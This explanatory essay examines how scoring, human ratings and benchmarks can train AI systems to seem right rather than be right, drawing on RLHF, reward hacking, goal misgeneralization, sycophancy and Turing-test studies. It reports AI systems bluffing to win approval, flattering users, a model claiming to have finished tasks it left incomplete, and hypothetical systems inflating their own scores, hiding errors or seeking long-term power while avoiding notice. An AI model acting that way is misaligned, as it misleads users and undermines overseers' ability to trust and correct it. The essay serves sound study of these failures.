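# How the design of evaluations shapes the goals that AI systems learn

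## What does it mean for an evaluation to select a goal?

In AI development, an evaluation is any procedure that scores a system's outputs. The scorer may be a person, another model or a program. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which lets developers compare systems. Developers use scores at nearly every stage, from training models to choosing between versions and publishing results at release. But a score can only reflect what the scorer can detect, and some AI safety researchers worry that systems built this way come to aim at looking capable rather than at being correct or useful.

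Suppose a company wants a program that summarises long reports. It asks a panel of readers to rate summaries from a few candidate programs, but doesn't show them the reports. One candidate writes, accurately, that a committee met and reached no decision. Another writes that the committee met on 4 March and voted seven to two to postpone, although the report contains neither the date nor the vote. Both sentences are clear and grammatical. Without the report, the readers can't tell that the second contains invented details, so they can rate the two equally, and may well rate the second higher because it is more detailed.

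Summarisation researchers have separate names for the qualities this panel is mixing up. *Podcast Summary Assessment* (2022) lists fluency, informativeness, faithfulness (whether a reader could infer the information from the source document) and factuality (whether the information is true, whatever its source). *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for human raters, adopts a definition of factual error that covers anything the source contradicts or does not state, heavily imply or logically entail. By that definition, the 4 March vote is an error even if it happened to take place. A rater without the source can judge fluency and guess at informativeness, but cannot judge faithfulness.

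Automatic scoring can have the same blind spot. A common measure called ROUGE counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one a person wrote. According to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that over 30% of the machine-written summaries they studied contained invented content, and that ROUGE scores did not correlate with faithfulness. The 30% figure describes the systems of that time and is little guide to current ones. The ROUGE finding matters more here, because a developer who picked the summariser with the best score would have learned almost nothing about whether it made things up.

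If the company keeps the inventive candidate, it has selected a program whose summaries please readers who do not have the source. This does not show that the program *aims* to please them, because it may simply be reproducing the style of news reports, which are full of dates and votes.

### How a language model is built

Most of the computing time goes into pretraining. The developers run huge amounts of text through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The developers then trained on a further 100 billion tokens,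 weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model.

The remaining nine days or so went on post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can then push the model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, sets out the standard version. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers and also ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. From the rankings the researchers trained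 a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number *r(x, y)*. Training fits these numbers so that the gap between two answers gives the chance that a labeller prefers one to the other:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of one means about a 73% chance. Correctness affects this formula only through labellers' preferences.

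The language model then answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. From each score the algorithm subtracts a penalty, β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the language model now assigns to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that it assigned after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the penalty's weight. An answer that has become much more likely since fine-tuning therefore needs a higher score to offset the penalty. The researchers added the penalty to limit "overoptimization of the reward model".

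A program can score some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that comes with tests. Ettinger and colleagues use reinforcement learning with this kind of scoring for mathematics, code and precise instruction following, and they extend reinforcement learning to general chat, where no such clean check exists. An automatic check prevents much bluffing, but it rewards any output that passes, even when the tests are faulty. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, imagines a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that cared only about passing the correct tests would earn less than one that also passed the erroneous tests and scored higher with the reward model.

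Testing and release come last. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, which the company treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is". Staff experts also talk to each candidate model, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks".

### The places where a score acts

Training pressure occurs when a score changes a model's parameters during training, making whatever produced a high score more likely. According to a company explanation quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thought this change, combined with others, may have tipped the model towards sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Training pressure can also be less direct.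 In rejection sampling, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents as a simple precursor to full reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores determine which outputs go into the next batch of training data.

Developers also use scores to choose among checkpoints and training recipes. Keeping one checkpoint and discarding another changes no parameters, but the score still determines which model is kept. The InstructGPT researchers ran their supervised training for 16 passes over the data, although the model was already overfitting after one, as measured the usual way by prediction error on held-back examples. They continued because the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving, and they chose the final supervised model by its reward-model score. They chose the prompt for their comparison model, plain GPT-3, by the same score, after two researchers each spent an hour looking for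 the prompt that produced the best answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had another company's model, Claude 2, compare its answers on 253 examples with those of the previous checkpoint.

Such choices can come well before the final model exists. Ettinger and colleagues made many decisions about their base model by training and comparing small models. Small models often do no better than chance on hard tasks, so the team built substitute metrics that could still distinguish between them. The recipe for the large model thus depends partly on a proxy for a benchmark score, which is itself a proxy for usefulness. Evaluations can also guide the decision to release a model. OpenAI shipped the April 2025 update based on positive test results, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

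After release, other people do the selecting. Users adopt some systems and drop others, and developers copy methods that seem to have worked. The InstructGPT team, for example, took its method from earlier work on summarisation and on continuing text in a given style. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, describes how this might go wrong with much more capable systems. If developers switch off the systems they catch deceiving people, the systems that are better at escaping notice are likely to stay in use. This is a thought experiment, and direct evidence about adoption is harder to find than evidence about training. Still, this kind of selection can happen without anyone intending it, since customers who never read the original reports will keep recommending the summariser that makes things up.

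One score can be used in several of these places. The InstructGPT researchers used their reward model both to train the final model and to choose the supervised model that training started from, so any blind spot it had would have affected both steps. Training and testing did differ in one respect, because labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

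### Proxies, reward hacking and goals

All these scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developers want. Goodhart's law, which goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's remarks on monetary policy in the 1970s, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Among ordinary summaries, for example, the readable ones may also tend to be accurate, because careful writers take care over both. But a long search for high readability ratings alone will eventually turn up summaries that readers love but no careful writer would have produced. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) cites a case from early RLHF work on summarisation, in which models produced text that scored very highly with the reward model but badly with human raters.

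Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Ngo and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2017, in which researchers used human feedback to train a controller to grab a ball with a claw. The controller learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it because it looked to them like a grasp. A system that simple very probably had no representation of a supervisor, so its behavior isn't evidence that it was trying to fool anybody.

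The claw tended to produce a camera image that resembled a grasp, and we can call this its behavioural target. The term describes only observed behaviour, not what happens inside the system. "Goal" is a stronger term for an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about across varied situations, including new ones. Cold Takes uses the chess computer Deep Blue to show that a system can have a goal without anything like human desire. Deep Blue calculates where its possible moves lead and favours those that lead towards checkmate, even in positions it has never encountered.

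Writers differ on what counts as a goal. For Ngo and colleagues, a system has a goal only if it internally represents possible outcomes and predictions about which plans lead to them, and consistently uses both to choose its actions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a much broader definition, in which a motivation is a pattern of computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. The term is used to model a system's inputs and outputs, without claiming that any distinct internal part corresponds to the motivation. Even a tendency to close every bracket in a program counts. This definition is useful for prediction, but finding a "motivation" to look successful in this sense establishes much less than finding a goal as Ngo and colleagues define it.

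The same behaviour can come from different goals. Ngo and colleagues describe a small experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a toy world, rewarding it for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth having, and an agent that aimed to collect keys would have behaved much like one that aimed to open boxes and earned much the same reward. When the researchers tested the agent in worlds with more keys than boxes, it went on competently gathering keys, most of which were no longer of any use. They could not have learned this from the training scores, however many they collected, because the two goals led to clearly different behaviour only when keys outnumbered boxes.

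### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

The worry about evaluations and goals contains three claims, and people often run them together.

One claim is that evaluations score apparent success at least as highly as real success. This claim is about scoring, so one can test it without knowing how the system was trained. For example, the company could give half its readers the original reports and see whether the ratings change. The lack of correlation between ROUGE and faithfulness is evidence of this sort.

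Another is that behaviour shifts towards making outputs look good rather than be good. Showing this requires separate measurements of how good the outputs look and how good they are, before and after training or selection. A flawed score doesn't always produce the shift. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever discovering some of the hacks that would have been rewarded, so training never reinforces them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* does report something like this shift. Its author, who worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, thinks AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. This is one heavy user's impression, from tasks harder than most people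 set, and a controlled measurement would be stronger evidence.

The hardest claim to establish is that a system has learned to pursue the appearance of success as a goal. The evidence has to come from new situations, where looking successful requires behaviour that training didn't reward. A Redwood Research author calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking", but suspects that much of it comes from an assortment of habits that did well in training, and doubts that a single coherent aim lies behind them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains why the difference matters. A capable system that really sought reward would have reason to find new ways of getting it as they became available, whereas a bundle of habits tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to produce a competent new strategy.

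Better test results won't show which of these a developer has. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* considers developers who change their training to reduce deception and then catch fewer cases of it. The system may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch it. Similarly, if the company retrains its summariser after complaints about invented facts, and the complaints fall, the program may be inventing fewer facts, inventing more plausible ones, or inventing them only in the kinds of report that customers don't check.

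## What do people reward when they judge whether a machine seems intelligent?

The idea of judging a machine by its conversation is older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to be worth discussing, with a game. In today's standard version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Turing expected that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

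Turing chose typed conversation because it hides the machine's body and voice, which he thought irrelevant, and lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. He also pointed out that we can't observe other people's thoughts either, and that we credit them with thinking because of how they behave. He expected good questioning to expose a machine that had only memorised its answers, as an oral examination exposes a student who has done the same.

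One objection is that the game rewards imitating a person, which sometimes calls for a worse answer. In an example from Turing's own paper, an interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds gets the reply 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing explained that a machine built to win the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

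Early programs impressed people with much less ability than Turing had in mind. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, looked for keywords in what people typed and turned their statements back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. It didn't understand the conversation, but some users confided in it. The Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike programs that began in 1991, had a similar weakness. The first winning program had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so an irrelevant reply could pass for a joke, and five of the ten judges took the program for a person.

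In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that the contest did little for research because it encouraged programmers to exploit how easily people are fooled. The organisers had limited each program to one topic and asked judges not to use trickery in their questions. These rules prevented the free and probing interrogation that Turing relied on, so Shieber's criticism applies more to the contest than to Turing's original proposal.

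### Passing as a person

Jones and Bergen (2026; preprint 2025), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, went back to the unrestricted version of the test. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to pick the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some undergraduates and the rest recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time.

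In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was picked 56% of the time. Both models had a persona prompt, an instruction to play a human character with a particular way of writing. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. Interrogators picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%. All these models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

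The most informative result here is that the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so GPT-4.5 had the same underlying knowledge and abilities with or without it. The interrogators were therefore responding mostly to the manner of its answers. Bergen thinks the models won partly by making humanlike mistakes, much as Turing had predicted, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. GPT-4o did no better than a program from the 1960s, which is hard to explain if interrogators were picking the more intelligent partner.

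In an earlier study by the same group, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and decided whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%. Here too, their explanations relied more on writing style and social or emotional cues than on knowledge or reasoning.

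Neither study shows that the models themselves had the goal of seeming human. The researchers told the models to act human, and Bergen doubts that the models could have worked out how to do so on their own.

### Confidence, length and agreement

Most people who rate AI systems want a good answer and aren't trying to spot a machine, so one might expect them to care less about manner. Several studies have tested this by comparing ratings with a separate measure of quality.

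In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained weaker models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Most of the training examples came from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers (people paid to do short tasks online) then compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of academic knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitators did no better than the same models before imitation training, and sometimes did worse, even when they were trained on more examples.

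In one example, ChatGPT and a model trained to imitate it were asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitator's was completely wrong, and a crowd worker who had never studied the subject would have had little chance of telling them apart. The imitators' high ratings did partly reflect a real improvement, since the models had often wandered off the task before imitation training and stayed on it afterward. But the ratings are not evidence that the imitators also knew more.

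*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) looked at confidence more directly. The researchers gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

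| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which actually contained the most. The cautious answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were looking for, but that alone can't easily explain a gap of 2% against 25%.

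A separate group of workers scored the same answers for overall quality, and these scores also correlated with how assertive the answers seemed (0.68). Raters may like assertive answers, or good answers may tend to sound assertive, and the correlation is consistent with either explanation. Hosking and colleagues also found that raters preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

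There is much more data on length from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a ranking. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who worked on the site, estimated how much style affected the votes. Their model has the same form as the reward-model formula in the previous section, with an added term for style:

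P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + w · d))

Here *s* is the strength of each model, *d* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *w* is how much that difference sways voters. The researchers included one such term for length and others for headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After they adjusted for style, some small models, such as GPT-4o mini, dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Those models are now outdated, but the method still works for new ones. However, a longer answer is sometimes better because it explains more, so the adjustment may take away some credit that the model deserved.

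People also reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models took the user's side. On questions about personal matters, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

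The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Participants who got the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the experiments, participants rated its answers about 9% higher in quality.

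A 9% difference is modest, and nobody knows who was at fault in the live chats, so some of the supportive answers may have been fair. The imagined conflicts are better evidence because the supportive reply contradicted what most people thought. Agreement also seems harder for raters to correct for than any other trait in these studies. A rater can look up a fact, but someone asking whether they treated a friend badly usually can't check the answer and has a stake in it.

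### Whether people are the right yardstick

Even a rater who caught every error could misjudge a machine's intelligence, because being good at a task doesn't always take much intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, and that the resulting system may be no better at anything else. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to learn draughts. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. On this view, if two systems get the same score but one needed ten examples and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent.

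Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on ideas that nearly all people have, such as objects, small numbers and symmetry, so that special knowledge shouldn't help much. AI systems did badly for several years, but in late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version of ARC.

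The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that such scores mean the same thing for a machine as they would for a person. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 conference talk, she describes giving o3 and two other models a simpler version of the puzzles and asking them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Otherwise, the models' rule was wrong or happened to fit the examples without using the intended idea. This evidence is indirect, because a model may not state the rule it actually used, but it suggests that correct answers alone can make a model's reasoning look more humanlike than it is.

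Mitchell compares the problem to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed. His questioners didn't know they were giving him the answers. More of the same tests would not have revealed this, as with the agent that collected keys.

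Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and question whether "human level" is a meaningful standard at all. They argue that the standard shifts, since people stopped treating chess as a mark of intelligence once machines mastered it. They also argue that it is vague, because there is no principled way to combine a system's strengths and weaknesses into one number, and that it favours what humans are good at. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability in some areas and surprising failures in others, sometimes within the same area. On this view, we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high IQ score, because any link between IQ scores and other abilities is a fact about humans. A silly mistake also doesn't show that a machine lacks intelligence in general.

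Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a written intelligence test might work well for people, but a dog would score zero because it can't read, and that score would tell us nothing about the dog's intelligence.

I think these arguments help explain the results on ratings. Among people, a fluent and well-organised explanation of a technical subject usually comes from someone who has studied it, so fluency is reasonable evidence of knowledge. But a language model can learn the form of such explanations without the content, as the ChatGPT imitators did, and then its fluency is no longer good evidence that it knows the subject. The arguments count mainly against general claims about intelligence, though. Whether a summary contains an invented vote is a factual question that doesn't depend on comparing machines with people.

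### How much human ratings can tell

Human ratings still reflect some real differences in quality. Hosking and colleagues sometimes slipped in an answer to a different question, and crowd workers rated it below the other answer over 97% of the time. Six of the ten kinds of error the researchers looked for lowered the overall scores, and the other four were rare. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. Gudibande and colleagues found that both ratings and scores on standard tests rose when they started from a larger model, so in that comparison the crowd workers were picking up a real difference in ability.

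Ordinary users can also agree fairly well with experts. Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues checked a sample of votes in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) and found that users and experts preferred the same answer 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% for two experts. But the check compared GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models, and agreement is presumably harder to reach when both answers are good.

Agreement also depends on what people are judging. Crowd workers and researchers gave similar figures for how many answers were off topic, which anyone can see by reading the question. They differed widely on factual errors, which take time to check, and on whether an answer misrepresented the material in the request. The workers also let one judgement affect another. They marked the slipped-in answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Hosking and colleagues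 suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and then find errors to match it.

Having workers look for specific errors before they give an overall score can help. When the researchers tried this, the scores reflected almost every kind of error more closely than the scores of workers who relied on their own sense of quality.

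## Why might a system come to aim at seeming right rather than being right?

If raters overlook confident mistakes, training on their ratings will tend to produce confident mistakes. Showing that the system will also *aim* at seeming right takes more argument. Training acts on what a system does, and different goals can lead to the same actions. A summariser that aims to be accurate and one that aims to please its readers will write the same sentence whenever the accurate sentence is also the pleasing one. Both then get the same score, so the score can't favour either goal.

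When the judge makes mistakes, such as accepting an invented detail or marking down an awkward truth, a system that aims to please the judge scores higher than one that aims to be right, because the judge's opinion determines the score. Even a small advantage can add up over many rounds of training, and the system may learn to aim for the judge's approval rather than the truth.

### A worked example

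Suppose a system can solve 70% of its tasks, and judges approve every correct answer but no admission of failure. If the system admits that it failed on the other 30%, the judges approve 70% of its work. Now suppose it bluffs on that 30% instead. The judges are fairly careful and catch 80% of the bluffs, but they approve the other 20%, which make up 6% of all tasks. They therefore approve 76% of the system's work.

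If *s* is the share of tasks that the system can solve and *c* is the share of bluffs that the judges catch, then:

approval when it admits failure = s

approval when it bluffs = s + (1 − s)(1 − c)

Better judges reduce the advantage of bluffing. If they caught 95% of the bluffs, the advantage would fall from 6 points to 1.5. Harder tasks probably increase it, because the system fails more often and the judges have more trouble checking its work. If judges caught only half the bluffs, a system that could solve 40% of its tasks would raise its approval from 40% to 70% by bluffing on the rest.

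The scoring rule matters too. In the example, a bluff that the judges catch scores no worse than an honest admission. If the judges took off a quarter of a point for each bluff they caught, the average gain from bluffing would be zero, and with a larger penalty, admitting failure would score better on average. Giving a fifth of a point for each admission would also make the two policies' average scores equal.

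With perfect judges, both policies score 70%, so something other than the score must determine which one the system learns.

Even the 76% result is about behaviour and doesn't establish what the system was aiming at. A system might bluff because it aims at approval, because it has a habit of never leaving an answer blank, or because it wrongly believes its guesses are good.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

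Ties of this kind are common in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples like the training data but kept back for testing. The researchers trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records, varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. The models scored about the same on held-out data, but in every application the researchers studied, they behaved differently on stress tests, which probe particular kinds of behaviour that matter in use.

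D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from a more familiar one, in which the test rewards the wrong thing. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink did help predict the diagnosis, so the best-scoring model would have had to use it. Judges who miss a fifth of the bluffs create the same sort of problem. Perfect judges would solve it, but training could still produce either of the tied policies.

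The same research suggests that models with the desired behaviour can score as well as models without it. A developer with perfect judges and a way to recognise the honest policy could therefore choose that policy without accepting a lower score. However, the models studied only classified inputs or made predictions, and the differences in their behaviour may have had nothing to do with goals.

A closer example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which also describes the experiment with keys and boxes. The researchers trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that ran to the end always got it. When the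 researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

The reward was correct, since the agent had received points only for the coin. The agent was in the same position as the system with perfect judges, and it still learned something the researchers didn't want.

A success rate alone can hide this kind of failure, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes a similarly trained agent that got the coin in 59% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

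Langosco's team found that the agent did much better when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. So a few cases that separate two goals can make a large difference, but they don't always. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When the researchers spread the cheese over an area around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that area became quite large. It is hard to know in advance which of these cases a language model with fairly careful judges will resemble.

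### What breaks a tie

How easy a goal is to learn can help determine which one a system adopts. Langosco's team expect a system to learn a proxy if the proxy relies on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. In one maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. They report that it went for the gem 89% of the time. Going to yellow things and going to lines would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the way it learned.

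Seeming right could be easier to learn than being right. Being right about tax law takes different knowledge from being right about chemistry, but a confident tone and a tidy layout help answers seem right in both subjects.

Unlike the game agents, a language model has learned a great deal before anyone rates its answers. It has seen the writing of careful experts and of people who bluff, and it can imitate either. Anthropic compares language models to authors who can write a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. If this is right, rewarding a few honest admissions might bring out a generally honest character, while rewarding bluffs might bring out one who bluffs in many other ways. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that the goals developers intend could start with an advantage because developers can make them very prominent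 to the model. It also predicts that pretraining will have less influence as developers use more reinforcement learning.

Simplicity and speed may conflict. A single goal that works everywhere might take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits. But a habit can produce an answer immediately, whereas a system pursuing a general goal may first have to work out what would serve it.

The order in which a system learns things also matters. A strategy that succeeds early gets repeated, and the added practice makes further success more likely. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and uses a simplified model to show how the final solution can depend on what a system happens to try first. Early failure can matter as much, since a system that gets caught bluffing a few times at the start may stop bluffing and never discover that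 subtler bluffs would have raised its score.

If the first judges are careless, a system may learn to bluff and keep bluffing after better judges replace them. Even if the new judges caught every bluff, bluffing would score the same as not bluffing unless they penalised it, so the score would give the system no reason to stop.

### What a system might be aiming at

The possible results of training are easiest to compare in a situation that training didn't cover. Suppose a system finishes an analysis, notices an error that its client will almost certainly never find, and also discovers a way to raise its own score directly.

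| What training produced | What it does about the error | What it does about the score |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of being correct | Corrects or reports it | Leaves it alone |
| An aim of winning approval | Reports it only if this client would appreciate that | Leaves it alone unless raising it would please someone |
| An aim of apparent success | Presents the work as sound | Raises it if someone will take it as a sign of good work |
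| An aim of getting a high score | Reports it only if that would score better | Raises it |
| A long-term aim that good scores serve | Does whatever helps it to stay in use | Raises it only if that serves the aim and is unlikely to be noticed |
| A bundle of habits | Does what it did with similar work in training | Probably ignores the opportunity if training had nothing like it |

Approval and apparent success are different goals that are easy to confuse. If a client obviously hopes for a particular answer, a system that aims at approval will lean towards it, while one that aims at apparent success may give a different one, as long as the work looks thorough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a related possible system, whose main aim is for things to look good to its developers, so that they never notice anything they would want to fix.

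The same essay considers a system that keeps the intended goal of being helpful, but training has given it the false belief that users want whatever gets a high score. It would behave much like a system that aims at the score, but it might behave better if someone convinced it that users wanted something else.

People disagree about how likely training is to give a system a long-term aim. A system that wanted power in ten years' time would have a reason to score well now, so that its developers would keep using it. One argument for expecting such an aim is that many different long-term aims would lead a system to score well, so training has many ways to arrive at one. But Redwood Research points out that such a system needs an extra step of reasoning, because it seeks good scores only for their later usefulness. If training only ever requires the system to score well, that step could fade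 away. Neither argument gives a way to calculate how likely a long-term aim is.

Real systems may well be mixtures. Even in CoinRun, the part of the agent that chose moves and the part that estimated future rewards had learned different proxies. The heavy user of Claude whose impressions Redwood Research published reports that Opus 4.5 often left out parts of large tasks and said it had finished. He also reports that it admitted this immediately if he asked whether it had followed all the instructions. A system firmly committed to looking successful would presumably have tried to hide the omissions. Habits or an aim of pleasing the person who asked would explain the admission more easily.

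The motivations that training produces may not last. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that systems may change their motivations by reflecting on them, and that this reflection could be the main influence on what they pursue.

### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that a system trained with rewards will not necessarily want them, because reward strengthens whatever processes in the system led to it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that point, the robot's network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins, so pressing the button strengthens that processing. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but its training has not strengthened any plan to get it pressed. It may even have a reason not to press the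 button itself, because doing so would train it to care about the button and put away less rubbish.

Turner agrees that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but says it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He also points out that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that mainly aim to pass on their genes.

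This objection is stronger against the score as a goal than against seeming right as a goal. In the worked example, 76 of every 100 pieces of work convince the judges and are approved, but only 70 of those 76 are correct. Reward is therefore more closely tied to convincing the judges than to being correct, so by Turner's reasoning training should favour convincing them more strongly. The result could still be a collection of convincing habits rather than a goal of seeming right.

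One reply to Turner is that language models, unlike his robot, learn about rewards, graders and exam technique during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore think about what a grader will reward from the start of reinforcement learning, which can strengthen those thoughts if they help earn reward. Turner said in the original essay that he hadn't analysed the effect of pretraining. He has since accepted that pretraining makes reward-seeking more likely, though he still doesn't expect reward-seeking to emerge spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

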